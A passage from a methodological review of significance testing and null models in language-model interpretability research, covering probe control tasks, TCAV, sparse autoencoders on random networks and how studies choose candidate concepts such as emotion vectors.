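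But random drawing is a poor null here, because some heads respond strongly to almost anything. In Pandey's controls, tasks about sentiment and topic, which have nothing to do with truth, still overlap at 4 to 7 times the chance level. That is the fair baseline for the 12 to 25 times found for tasks that involve correctness. The difference is still large, but much less dramatic than the p-values suggest. Correcting for the number of models tested, twelve here, wouldn't fix this, because the error is in the choice of null.

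The choice of what to count as one observation also matters. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked models to name as many animals as possible and looked for signs in the activations that a model was about to switch categories, such as from sea animals to pets. They corrected the layer-by-layer results with Benjamini-Hochberg and checked that their main result didn't depend on how many top-scoring words they read from each layer. Every list came from the same prompt, repeated with 100 random seeds, so the very small p-values show that the pattern would recur with more seeds, but not that it would recur with lists of countries or tools. The correction also doesn't account for the choice of category words to track in the activations, such as "water" and "pet".

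*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the strictest cutoff among these papers, 0.01/120, or about 0.00008. It ran ten trials of its probes and compared models with a paired permutation test that treats the trials as observations. If there are only ten pairs, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to swap them, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so the test could never reach the cutoff. Repeated trials on the same data also aren't independent evidence about a model.

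A test can account for choices made before it was run. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) identified four important attention heads in Gemma 4 31B by switching heads off. All four were among the top 38 of 192 heads on a score for copying text, which has a probability of 0.0013 under random shuffling. This result depends heavily on the cutoff. With the top 15, only one of the four qualifies and the p-value is 0.28, while with the top 31 all four qualify and it is 0.0006. The paper says that it fixed 38 in advance, but also reports a permutation test for readers who doubt this. In each shuffle, the test takes the best result over three different scores and three cutoffs, as a researcher searching for a match would have done. The p-value rises tenfold, to 0.013, and remains below 0.05. The paper says this allows for a full search, which is an overstatement because a determined researcher would try more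 than three cutoffs. The shuffles also keep the four heads fixed, so the p-value doesn't account for any choices made in finding them.

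## Controls with random labels, random concepts and untrained models

A p-value depends on the baseline the researcher chooses. The overlaps Pandey found between attention heads looked much less dramatic when compared with unrelated tasks than with random draws. Probes have the same problem, since a part-of-speech probe can beat guessing by a wide margin even on an untrained network. To find out how much of a score comes from the trained model, the researcher removes something specific, such as the real labels or the learned weights, reruns the method and checks how much of the score remains.

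| Null model | What it removes | What it keeps | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Any link between texts and labels | The activations and the frequency of each label | The probe fitted noise |
| One random label per word | The meaning of the labels | The rule that a word always has the same label | The probe memorised a label for each word |
| Random concept sets | The concept that the examples share | The number of examples and the way of computing the vector | Any vector computed this way would score as well |
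| Rotated activations | The role of individual neurons and the fit with later weights | All distances and angles between activations | The model's own coordinates don't matter to the finding |
| Partly randomized network | What some of the layers learned | The other trained weights, often the embeddings | The information comes from the parts left intact |
| Fully randomized network | Everything the model learned | The architecture and the text | The text and the architecture are enough |

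The shuffled-label control is the easiest test in this table to pass. A probe that detects the word "success" instead of ambition will pass it, because the word is correlated with the label.

Rotated activations are easy to misuse. A rotation multiplies every activation $h$ by a matrix $R$ with $R^\top R = I$, so that

$$(Rw)\cdot(Rh) = w \cdot h, \qquad \|Rw\| = \|w\|.$$

Every linear probe on the original activations has a counterpart on the rotated activations with the same scores and a weight vector of the same length. A linear probe retrained after the rotation will therefore have the same accuracy as before, whatever the model has learned. Comparing original and rotated activations is only useful if the finding concerns single neurons, or if the researcher keeps a fixed tool such as the logit lens or an existing SAE. If the best "fear neuron" is no better than the best coordinate after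 a random rotation, there is no reason to single out that neuron.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the control that gives each word one random label. They probed ELMo, an early language model with two layers that take context into account, for the part of speech of each word in a standard collection of parsed English, using 45 possible tags. For the control task, they drew a tag at random for each distinct word, in proportion to how common the real tags were, and used it wherever the word appeared. If "cat" drew the tag for prepositions, it was labelled a preposition in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. It can only guess at words missing from the training data, which limits its accuracy.

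Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are some of the results, in percent, with two of the random-tag figures worked out by subtraction:

| Probe and network | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
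| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network on ELMo's word embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The larger MLP is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags and more than 21 points more accurate on random ones. Its small advantage on real tags is therefore poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech non-linearly. Dropout, then the most popular way to control a probe's complexity, didn't reliably improve selectivity, but cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised it from 4.5 to 16.6. Hewitt and Liang picked that size by hand and report its results on the same development data they used to choose it, but the increase is too large for that to explain.

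On real part-of-speech tags, layer 2 beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points with a linear probe and does slightly worse with an MLP probe (97.0 against 97.1). These accuracies alone don't show that layer 2 has learned anything about parts of speech. But the linear probe's accuracy on random tags is ten points lower on layer 2 than on the untrained network, so word identity is harder to read there. Since the probe still does as well on the real tags, Hewitt and Liang infer that it relies on something the layer has learned.

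Selectivity is hard to compare between tasks. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on in a sentence. Their control for this task gave each distinct word one of three rules, which attached it to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last. An MLP probe reached 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. Selectivity is this low partly because one of three rules is easier to memorise than one of 45 tags.

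*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of the control task, in which "love" has only one tag even though it can be a noun or a verb in English. Without that ambiguity, no method can do better than a lookup table with no learned parameters that returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. The control therefore tests memorisation of words and looks little like a real linguistic task.

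Control accuracy depends on the probe and on how easily it can identify words from the network's activations, so a change in selectivity can come from either. Hewitt and Liang's statement that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself" is therefore wrong if it means that the network makes no difference. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran the control task on a random model, accuracy fell substantially for all three probing methods tested. Control accuracy also differed between networks in Hewitt and Liang's own results, but there the untrained network gave the higher accuracy.

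In their recent review, Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy, and take a high value to indicate that the activations encode the property. This slightly overstates what selectivity shows. High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe's accuracy comes from memorising individual words, but we couldn't tell from it that Klein's "service" probe also responds to remarks about food.

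Random-label controls work best when researchers adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to tell "recovering" from failed hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could score well by identifying a state's position. The paper's first control gives all states at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe can score from position alone. Its second, stricter control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomises which states are labelled as successes. The real probes had a higher AUROC than this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. The control probes used the regularisation chosen for the real probes,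 which may have lowered their scores slightly but is very unlikely to explain differences this large.

### Random concept sets in TCAV

Concept vectors raise a different problem because the procedure for computing one always returns a vector, even when the examples share no concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) addressed this in Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the method that made concept vectors popular. TCAV was built for image classifiers, and its standard example is testing whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras.

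The researcher collects images of striped things and a batch of random images, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at some layer. The direction $v$ at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the concept vector. For each zebra image $x$ with activation $f(x)$, the method computes

$$S(x) = \nabla h_{\text{zebra}}(f(x)) \cdot v,$$

where $h_{\text{zebra}}$ is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of that activation. $S(x)$ is positive if a small step towards "striped" raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this happens, so 0.5 means that stripes have no consistent effect. As *α-TCAV* (2026) notes, the score measures how common positive effects are. It can be 1 even if every effect is tiny.

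Replacing the striped images with random ones would also produce a vector and a score. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained the vector, typically 500 times, each time against a different batch of random images, and used a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5. They say the test filtered out spurious results, such as a high score for "dotted" in zebras at one layer. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, but divided the significance level by only two even though they tested several concepts at many layers.

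A worse problem with the t-test is that it tests whether the average score is exactly 0.5, and with 500 runs almost any deviation is significant. If the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the average is $0.1/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.0045$, and an average of 0.52 gives a t-value of about 4.5. The runs also use the same concept images, so their vectors resemble each other. A random set of images, reused as the concept in every run, could give equally consistent scores.

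Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, measured the false positive rate of TCAV's t-test. They paired concepts with classes that seemed unrelated, texture with great white sharks and colour with aprons, and counted every significant result as a false positive. The t-test was significant every time, with or without correction for multiple tests. Their own method takes a real step along the concept vector instead of using the gradient, and compares the result with those from vectors trained on shuffled concept labels. It gave 13% false positives for texture and 5% for colour, and none after a Bonferroni correction. These percentages would fit two of 15 tests (three textures at five layers) and one of 20 (four colours at five layers), so the true rates are quite uncertain.

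They also varied the score and the null separately for the texture example. With TCAV's score, the false-positive rate was 100% for the t-test, 80% against random vectors and 60% against vectors trained on shuffled labels. With their own score, the rates were 93%, 40% and 13%. Random vectors are probably too weak a baseline because real activations hardly vary along many of them, which is also a concern for steering experiments. Vectors trained on shuffled labels are at least made from real activations.

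The remaining 60% might not all be errors of the test. As Pfau and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows whether the network uses texture to recognise sharks. Shuffling also removes the concept from the vector, so a significant result may only mean that a real texture direction affects the network more than noise does. Pfau and colleagues considered using an untrained network, where the right answer is known. But concept classifiers are often less accurate there, so a low false-positive rate might not carry over to trained networks.

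Later work kept the t-test but changed the comparison. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) trains vectors to separate one random set from another, and requires the concept's scores to differ from those of the random vectors at p < 0.01. The random vectors' average score is often close to 0.5, but the researcher no longer has to assume that it is. The test still compares averages, so more runs will make smaller differences significant. More runs can also leave fewer random images for each vector, as in an implementation described in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), which divides a fixed pool of random images among the runs.

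### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

SAE features get their names after training, so there are no labels to shuffle. The natural null is a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

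- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with all weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals;
- a model randomized in the same way except for its trained embedding and output matrices;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

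For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and had Llama-3.1-70B describe each one from texts that activated it. The model then received the description and texts with some tokens marked, and judged whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. The AUROC of these judgments is the feature's interpretability score.

In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomized models overlapped, while the version with noise embeddings stayed near chance. Measures of how well the SAE rebuilds the activations showed broadly the same pattern. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained one, so trained models became harder to distinguish from randomized ones as size increased. The result for the smallest models agrees with an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, in which the scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

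Looking at which words activate a feature helps to explain this. Take the texts on which a feature is most active, and let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A feature that is active only on the token "bank" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the randomized models it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way, so many of their features were active on only one or a few tokens. Such features are very easy to describe, and a random network can produce them because each word still enters with its own fixed vector. With noise embeddings, words have no fixed vectors, and the scores fall to chance.

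These results show that a good description score is weak evidence that a feature represents an abstract concept. To justify the label "financial risk", a feature needs to be active on passages about risk that don't use the obvious words. The results don't show that the features of trained models are spurious, and Heap and colleagues say that some clearly come from learned computation. Heap and colleagues leave open why random networks also yield features that are easy to describe. Text may already consist of many elements that each appear rarely, and a random network may preserve this structure, or the network may create some of it itself.

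### A significance test against 100 random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (ICML 2026) turns comparison with an untrained network into a formal test. Its opening example uses 300 film reviews and a randomly initialized BERT. Many of the network's principal components correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The correlations were deliberately left uncorrected for multiple comparisons, and according to the paper, a standard correction should remove them. However, correction alone does not rule out results that are large compared with chance but typical of a random network.

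For these, the researcher chooses a measure of success $T$, such as the probe's test accuracy, and computes it for the real model. They then randomize the network $B$ times and repeat the whole analysis each time, including training the probe. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\{T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

The formula is the same as for shuffled labels, with random networks in place of shuffles. All three of the paper's experiments use $B = 100$, so their p-values cannot be below 0.0099.

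The paper averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 film reviews and trained a linear probe for sentiment at each layer, with ten-fold cross-validation. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random networks. At a significance level of 0.05, this means that at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one. The gap between the trained and random networks grew in later layers. Averaging probably made the random networks harder to beat, since an average retains much about which words are in the text, as with Abdelwahab and colleagues' pooled probe.

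The next test probed for parts of speech using the activation of each token in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers did significantly better than the random networks. The effects were also much smaller against the random networks than against a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

**Place coordinates.** The last experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names, following Gurnee and Tegmark's work on whether language models contain a map of the world. The paper randomized the transformer blocks but kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates (an $R^2$ of about 0.45). After the random blocks, $R^2$ fell to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained model's final layers did better than the randomized ones by about 25 standard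 deviations of the null distribution.

The size of a gap of 25 standard deviations depends on how much the random networks differ from each other. If their $R^2$ values had a standard deviation of 0.004, the gap would be 0.1. The paper also concludes that the model eventually encodes space beyond what its embeddings contain. To support that conclusion, a layer's $R^2$ has to exceed the embeddings' 0.45, not just the 0.38 left after random blocks. A layer with an $R^2$ of 0.42 would pass the test while carrying less linearly readable information about location than the model's input.

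The paper tests each layer separately and doesn't describe any correction across layers. BERT has 12 layers after the embeddings, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most $0.05/12 \approx 0.0042$. No layer could reach this with 100 random networks; it would take at least 239. The paper's remark that 20 networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05 is true only for a single test. The missing correction can't have caused the negative result for sentiment, and it is unlikely to matter for a gap of 25 standard deviations. It could matter for the middle layers in the part-of-speech experiment. A maximum-statistic test over the layers would correct for this without any more networks.

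The p-values are also computed on a fixed set of sentences. They measure how unusual the trained model is among networks with random weights, not how much the result would vary with a new sample of reviews.

### Beating chance and beating an untrained model

The difference between the two baselines is easy to see if we split up a probe's advantage over guessing:

$$A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{chance}} = (A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{untrained}}) + (A_{\text{untrained}} - A_{\text{chance}}).$$

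The last bracket measures how well the probe can do using only the words and the architecture. Even when the embeddings are random, "excellent" has the same vector every time it enters the network, so a probe can learn to associate that vector with favourable reviews. A researcher who compares the probe only with chance will credit this success to the model. Only the first bracket on the right measures what training added, so it must be positive to support a claim that the model infers or computes a concept.

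If a probe scores no higher on the trained network than on random ones, the trained network may still contain the information. Suppose the concept is "the text mentions a shark". A probe might score close to 100% on the trained network and on any random one, so the trained network can't score much higher. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the layers of BERT that failed its part-of-speech test do contain information about parts of speech, much of which is already available from the token embeddings and survives random layers. Someone who only wants a detector may not care where the information comes from, though a classifier that looks at the words alone might then work just as well and need less compute.

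A less obvious failure can also occur when a trained network replaces information about individual words with something more abstract. If a probe can use both equally well, its accuracy stays the same even though the model has learned a lot. This appears to happen in ELMo's second layer, and only the control task revealed it. The best remedy is to choose a concept that a linear probe cannot read from the words themselves, which the paper also suggests as a useful contrast.

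### Why several explanations can pass

The paper itself calls removing dead-salmon results "a low bar". It argues that correcting for multiple tests and measuring uncertainty deal with estimation error, and that well-chosen null models deal with much of the mismatch between what a study measures and what it claims. Neither approach helps when several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, because even unlimited data of the same kind wouldn't single out one answer.

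The paper gives an example of a system whose input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A researcher looks for the part responsible by setting everything else to 0. The system still gives the correct output with only $A$ left, with only $B$ left, or with both. All three explanations therefore have no errors, and a comparison with random systems would give no reason to prefer one of them. Choosing the simplest rules out the explanation that uses both parts, but $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable, so no neutral preference can decide between them.

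More interventions can separate the candidate explanations. If we set $A$ to 1 while the input is 0, the real system outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only $B$ predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the explanation with only $A$, which leaves the one with both. When at least one candidate is exactly right, adding interventions like these can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

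According to the paper, its argument is compatible with the view that a network really does implement one particular algorithm, because a researcher who holds this view still needs evidence that picks out the right algorithm.

Probes have their own version of the problem. Take 300 sentences with activations of 4,096 numbers each, and a probe with weights $w$. The activations span at most 300 dimensions, so there are at least 3,796 dimensions of vectors $u$ with $h_i \cdot u = 0$ for every sentence $i$. For all of these,

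$$h_i \cdot (w + u) = h_i \cdot w.$$

The probes $w$ and $w + u$ agree on the score of each of the 300 sentences, but they may disagree on the next one. Regularisation selects one of them by preferring small weights, which is an assumption about the concept rather than something learned from the data. More sentences reduce this ambiguity, but they won't separate two attributes that always occur together. Probes for the two attributes are equally accurate, and both can outperform probes trained with shuffled labels and probes trained on a hundred random networks. Distinguishing the attributes requires texts in which only one of them changes, like Klein's edited reviews.

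## How studies choose their candidate concepts

A control with random labels or an untrained model tests a concept the researcher has already chosen. It can show that a probe for ambition merely responds to certain words, but it can't show that greed would have been a better concept to look for. A study can find only the concepts in its candidate set. If the researcher chose concepts that seemed likely to work, the success rate for those concepts is poor evidence about others.

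### Five ways to build a list

| Source of the concepts | What the study will miss | Where selection enters |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's own judgement | Concepts the researcher didn't think of | Concepts that did badly in early tests may disappear from the list |
| A theory or dictionary | Distinctions the theory doesn't make | The choice of theory, and any entries the researcher skips |
| Suggestions from a language model | Concepts that models seldom mention | The prompt, the number of attempts and the editing afterwards |
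| The vocabulary | Concepts that need a phrase rather than a word | The choice of word list and word type |
| Features learned first and named afterwards | Concepts that the SAE didn't learn as a single feature | The choice of which features to name and show |

Choosing concepts by hand is the natural method for monitoring, since someone who wants to detect envy has to put envy on the list. Abdelwahab and colleagues chose their four concepts this way and say that the set spans several categories. Many other sets of four would also do so, so their results are good evidence about these four but weak evidence about other concepts.

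A theory can supply a complete list of concepts, so the researcher doesn't have to decide on each one. Hewitt and Liang took their 45 part-of-speech tags from their corpus, so they couldn't leave out tags that a probe tends to confuse. No list of emotions or values is as settled.

The vocabulary is the easiest source to sample at random, but it leaves out concepts that take more than one word to express, such as "reward hacking" and "staying outwardly calm while angry".

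Learned features are the most likely source of concepts nobody had thought of. Abdelwahab and colleagues object that researchers can't specify the concepts in advance, that the same features aren't guaranteed to appear in another model, and that each SAE needs more than a billion training examples. Researchers also still select concepts, but they do it after the features are learned. Enkhbayar tested 512 of 32,768 features, and researchers who show ten well-named features in a paper may have picked them from thousands.

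### Anthropic's 171 emotion words

Sofroniew and colleagues describe their 171 emotion words as diverse and print the full list. A second team told to find diverse emotion words would probably come up with a different one, and that would change every vector, since the baseline is the mean over the whole list. If $m_e$ is the mean activation on the stories for emotion $e$ (12 on each of 100 topics), and $\bar m$ the mean over all 171 emotions, the vector is

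$$v_e = m_e - \bar m.$$

Adding $r$ more words, whose stories have the mean activation $a$, shifts all 171 vectors by

$$\frac{r}{171 + r}\,(\bar m - a).$$

Adding 19 words for kinds of gloom would therefore move every vector, including the one for "happy", by a tenth of the distance between the old average and the average for the gloomy words. The team says that its qualitative findings don't depend on removing the directions that account for half the variance on neutral text.

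The team validated the vectors in several ways, most of which covered only part of the list. People read 300 of the about 205,000 stories, ten for each of 30 emotions, to check that the intended emotion was there. The team also wrote 12 prompts that imply an emotion without naming it, such as a message from someone whose dog died that morning, and measured the scores just before the model's reply. The matching vector was usually strongly active.

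The vector for "loving" was active on all 12 prompts, including the one about a break-in. Sofroniew and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is preparing a caring reply. In a second set of eight prompts, the "loving" score always rose between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, even when the user was complaining about a boring sales report. That fits their interpretation, but it would also fit a vector that tracks an AI assistant's ordinary attentiveness and may be labelled "loving" only because that was the closest word on a list of emotions.

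A probe's scores are harder to explain by vocabulary when only a number changes between prompts, such as the dose in "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". In a similar prompt, the "terrified" score in later layers was higher for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, so the probe responded to what the number meant in context.

The team also asked the model to choose between 64 activities in pairs and turned the choices into Elo ratings. They then correlated these ratings with each emotion's score on the activities. The correlation was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". With 64 activities, the best of 171 vectors unrelated to the ratings would reach only about 0.34, so picking the strongest correlations from the list can't explain these values. The team also steered the model with 35 of the 171 vectors, chosen to cover both positive and negative correlations, by adding each vector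 to the activations while the model ran. As expected, "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, the size of the effect closely followed the original correlation (r = 0.85).

The direction along which the vectors vary most accounts for 26% of the variance and runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. For the 45 words that also appear in a study of human ratings, position along this direction correlates with rated pleasantness at 0.81. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, and expect that a simple text-embedding model might produce a similar structure.

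### The emotion results on open models

Other researchers can't run this study on Claude's activations, so they have to replicate it on open models. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) extended the story method to 1,036 pairs of concepts in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They repeated the Tylenol test, added ibuprofen and cough syrup, and, as a control, used a prompt with a rising number of walking steps. In all three models, the values for the vectors they plotted rose with the dose of each drug and stayed nearly flat for steps.

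The way they chose these vectors weakens the replication. For each of the 1,036 vectors, they computed the average rise over the three drugs minus the rise for steps, then plotted the two highest for each model next to a single random direction. The best two of 1,036 will look strong whatever the vectors represent. A fair comparison would plot the best two of 1,036 random directions, or choose the fear vector in advance and report its result, whatever it is. The result shows that the dose affects these models' activations along some of the concept directions, but it is much weaker evidence that fear in particular rises with the dose.

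The replication of the emotion vectors' structure is more convincing, but it makes the original finding less distinctive. The strongest shared direction among the 1,036 vectors also runs from good to bad, and it accounts for 23% to 25% of the variance, depending on the model. Yet only 13 of the 1,036 pairs are emotional opposites, and most of the others concern things like honesty, oversight and computer code. It therefore seems that a researcher would find a good–bad axis in almost any list of concepts that people have opinions about, so finding one among emotion words is little evidence that the model organises emotions as humans do.

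### What 171 axes leave out

The scores on 171 emotion vectors can't register anything that lies outside them. Put the vectors into a matrix $V$, one per row, so that the scores for an activation $h$ are $Vh$. For every $u$ with $Vu = 0$,

$$V(h + u) = Vh.$$

Each of the 171 vectors is a difference from their common mean, so they sum to zero and span at most 170 dimensions. In a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the activations could change along at least 3,926 dimensions without affecting any emotion score. Many of these dimensions may contain nothing of interest, but we can't identify them from the scores.

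A list that contains only emotions can support the finding that "terrified" responds to an overdose, but it is poorly suited to describing a model's overall state. The highest of 171 emotion scores always belongs to an emotion, even when the model is doing something unemotional, such as filling in a tax form. To learn whether emotions matter more than other things in the activations, the researcher has to put other things on the list. Sofroniew and colleagues accept this. They say that the method would work for many other concepts, such as hunger and physical soreness, and they don't claim that emotions have a special status or a stronger representation.

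The researchers themselves found a representation that their list of 171 words had missed. While looking for a different kind of emotion probe, they came across "deflected" emotion, where a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry. This representation may be more useful than most of the listed words for monitoring a model for concealment. They found it only because they had generated dialogues in which characters hide what they feel.

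### From 171 words to 1,036 pairs

A longer list of candidates misses fewer concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues sorted their 1,036 pairs into 148 classes, from Big Five personality traits to sleeper agents. The only human input for each pair was a sentence or two of guidance, which the team drafted with the help of language models and then finalised. Two other models then wrote 1,000 stories for each end of each pair, in five languages and ten genres. These more than two million stories cost about $500 in total, so the cost of texts is no longer a good reason to study only four concepts.

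The list still reflects its makers' interests. The class on reasoning and solution quality has 36 pairs, while the one on humour has three. At least ten class names include the word "selected", as in "Jailbreak Personas (selected)", and readers can't tell what the team dropped without seeing the longer lists.

Each vector is the mean activation on stories with the concept minus the mean on stories with its named opposite, where paired stories share a setting and characters. Scherbakov and colleagues prefer this to the emotion study's baseline, which is the average of many mostly negative emotions. They argue that a "calm" vector measured against that average will largely capture the difference between pleasant and unpleasant rather than between calm and anxious, and that its meaning will change when the list of emotions changes. The second point follows from the formula above. The first is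 plausible because much of the variation among emotion vectors is about pleasantness, but they present it as an argument and not a measurement.

When a probe pairs a concept with a named opposite, the score for one is the score for the other with the sign reversed. A probe that pairs fear with calm therefore can't distinguish more fear from less calm. When the team gave coding agents impossible tests, they found that scores moved towards fear as the failures accumulated, but the same change is also, by construction, a fall in the opposite concept.

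With so many concepts, some may be the same thing under two names. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth against coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with empathy against indifference, 0.887 with emotional availability against withdrawal, and 0.850 with care against harm. The warmth vector's median cosine with the other concepts is 0.163. If activations varied equally in all directions, the scores for warmth and empathy would also correlate at 0.943 and share 89% of their variance.

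To test whether such neighbours are distinct, Scherbakov and colleagues split each concept's stories in half and computed a vector from each half. The angle between these two vectors estimates the noise from having a limited number of stories. They then compared this noise, after correcting it for the full set of stories, with the distance to the nearest other concept, measuring both by the sine of the angle. For warmth and empathy the distance is

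$$\sqrt{1 - 0.943^2} \approx 0.33.$$

Two halves of the same concept's stories typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.994, which corresponds to a sine of 0.11. The distance to the neighbour is thus about three times the noise, even before the correction. The corrected ratio was above 2.4 for every concept in all three models.

This rules out that any two of the vectors are noisy copies of the same direction, but it doesn't establish that the model treats warmth and empathy as different things. The noise is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of stories, so four times as many stories would double the ratio. With enough stories, any consistent difference between two sets will pass, even if the only difference is that the stories about empathy contain more conversations. A better test, which the ratio doesn't provide, is whether the warmth probe can separate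 warm characters who lack empathy from empathetic characters who are cold.

Scherbakov and colleagues also measured how many directions the whole list amounts to. From the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the matrix of all 1,036 vectors, they computed the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4},$$

which equals 10 if the vectors spread evenly over ten directions. For Qwen3-8B it was 10.3. This isn't a hard limit, since it takes 46 directions to account for 90% of the variance. Still, a researcher who finds that 200 of the 1,036 concepts respond to a jailbreak may have found a handful of things that changed.

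The poles of most pairs also differ in wording. A simple classifier that only counts words and word pairs separated the two kinds of English story with a median AUROC of 0.986. The hardest pairs to separate were those whose poles use similar language, such as egoism against altruism (0.719) and truthfulness against lying (0.834). So an AUROC near 1 on held-out stories is no evidence that the model had to infer anything. In ten pairs, the team replaced the 60 most telling words with neutral nouns and recomputed the vectors. Eight kept a cosine of at least 0.94 with the original. The vector for "utilitarian push" fell to 0.78, so it probably depended more on vocabulary. Those eight may still depend on wording beyond a few telltale words, because 60 words are a small part of what distinguishes two sets of stories.

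### Negative examples and near neighbours

A probe learns whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones, so the negatives define the concept as much as the positives do. Abdelwahab and colleagues call the step of defining the concept delineation. They begin with a written definition, because they treat a concept as a set of features that decide whether something belongs to it. One copy of GPT-4o then writes passages with the concept, and another writes matching passages without it. The team changes the setting every five examples, from sports to politics to music. Both copies imitate 30,000 sentence templates that don't depend on any concept, so other researchers can use the templates for new concepts.

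The shared template removes many accidental differences between the positive and negative examples. If the positives were long speeches and the negatives short remarks, a probe could score well by measuring length. Templates also make it harder for the generator to set all its ambition passages in offices. Keeping only pairs with opposite labels removes errors, but it probably removes borderline passages too, since the generator and the labelling model tend to disagree on those. The probe's accuracy is then measured on fairly clear cases.

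"Without ambition" also lets the generator choose what to write instead. In the published example, the negative passage has Sarah saying "I need the followers to see this". A probe could separate it from Jake's wish to reach a million followers by detecting a numerical target, determination, or confidence about the future. These are all closely related to ambition, and a passage that lacks ambition will often lack them too. The team could partly check for this with little extra work, since it also built datasets for investigation, democracy and envy. If the ambition probe is often active on envious passages that a labeller finds free of ambition, it has learned something broader than ambition.

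The choice of candidate concepts can change a result substantially. Suppose a fear probe is active on 90 of 100 fearful passages and 2 of 100 neutral ones. Its match share, the fraction of active passages that are fearful, is 90/92, or 98%. If we add 100 passages with anxiety but no fear, and the probe is active on 80 of them, its match share falls to 90/172, or 52%, although the probe is the same. The probe detects something that fear and anxiety have in common, which the neutral passages could not reveal.

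The emotion study gives reasons to expect such overlap. Its vectors for fear and anxiety cluster together, and the token fragment "trem" is among the top five for both "afraid" and "nervous". The test prompts for these two emotions were a break-in and a job interview, which differ in much more than the kind of fear. This is not a flaw if the claim is only that the model represents something like fear. To support a claim about fear rather than anxiety, the researcher needs stories with the same setting and characters, in which one character faces a present danger and the other worries about what might happen.

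The paired design makes this easy to set up, with anxiety as the named opposite of fear. Write the two mean activations as a shared part $s$ plus a specific part for each emotion:

$$m_{\text{fear}} - m_{\text{anx}} = (s + f) - (s + a) = f - a.$$

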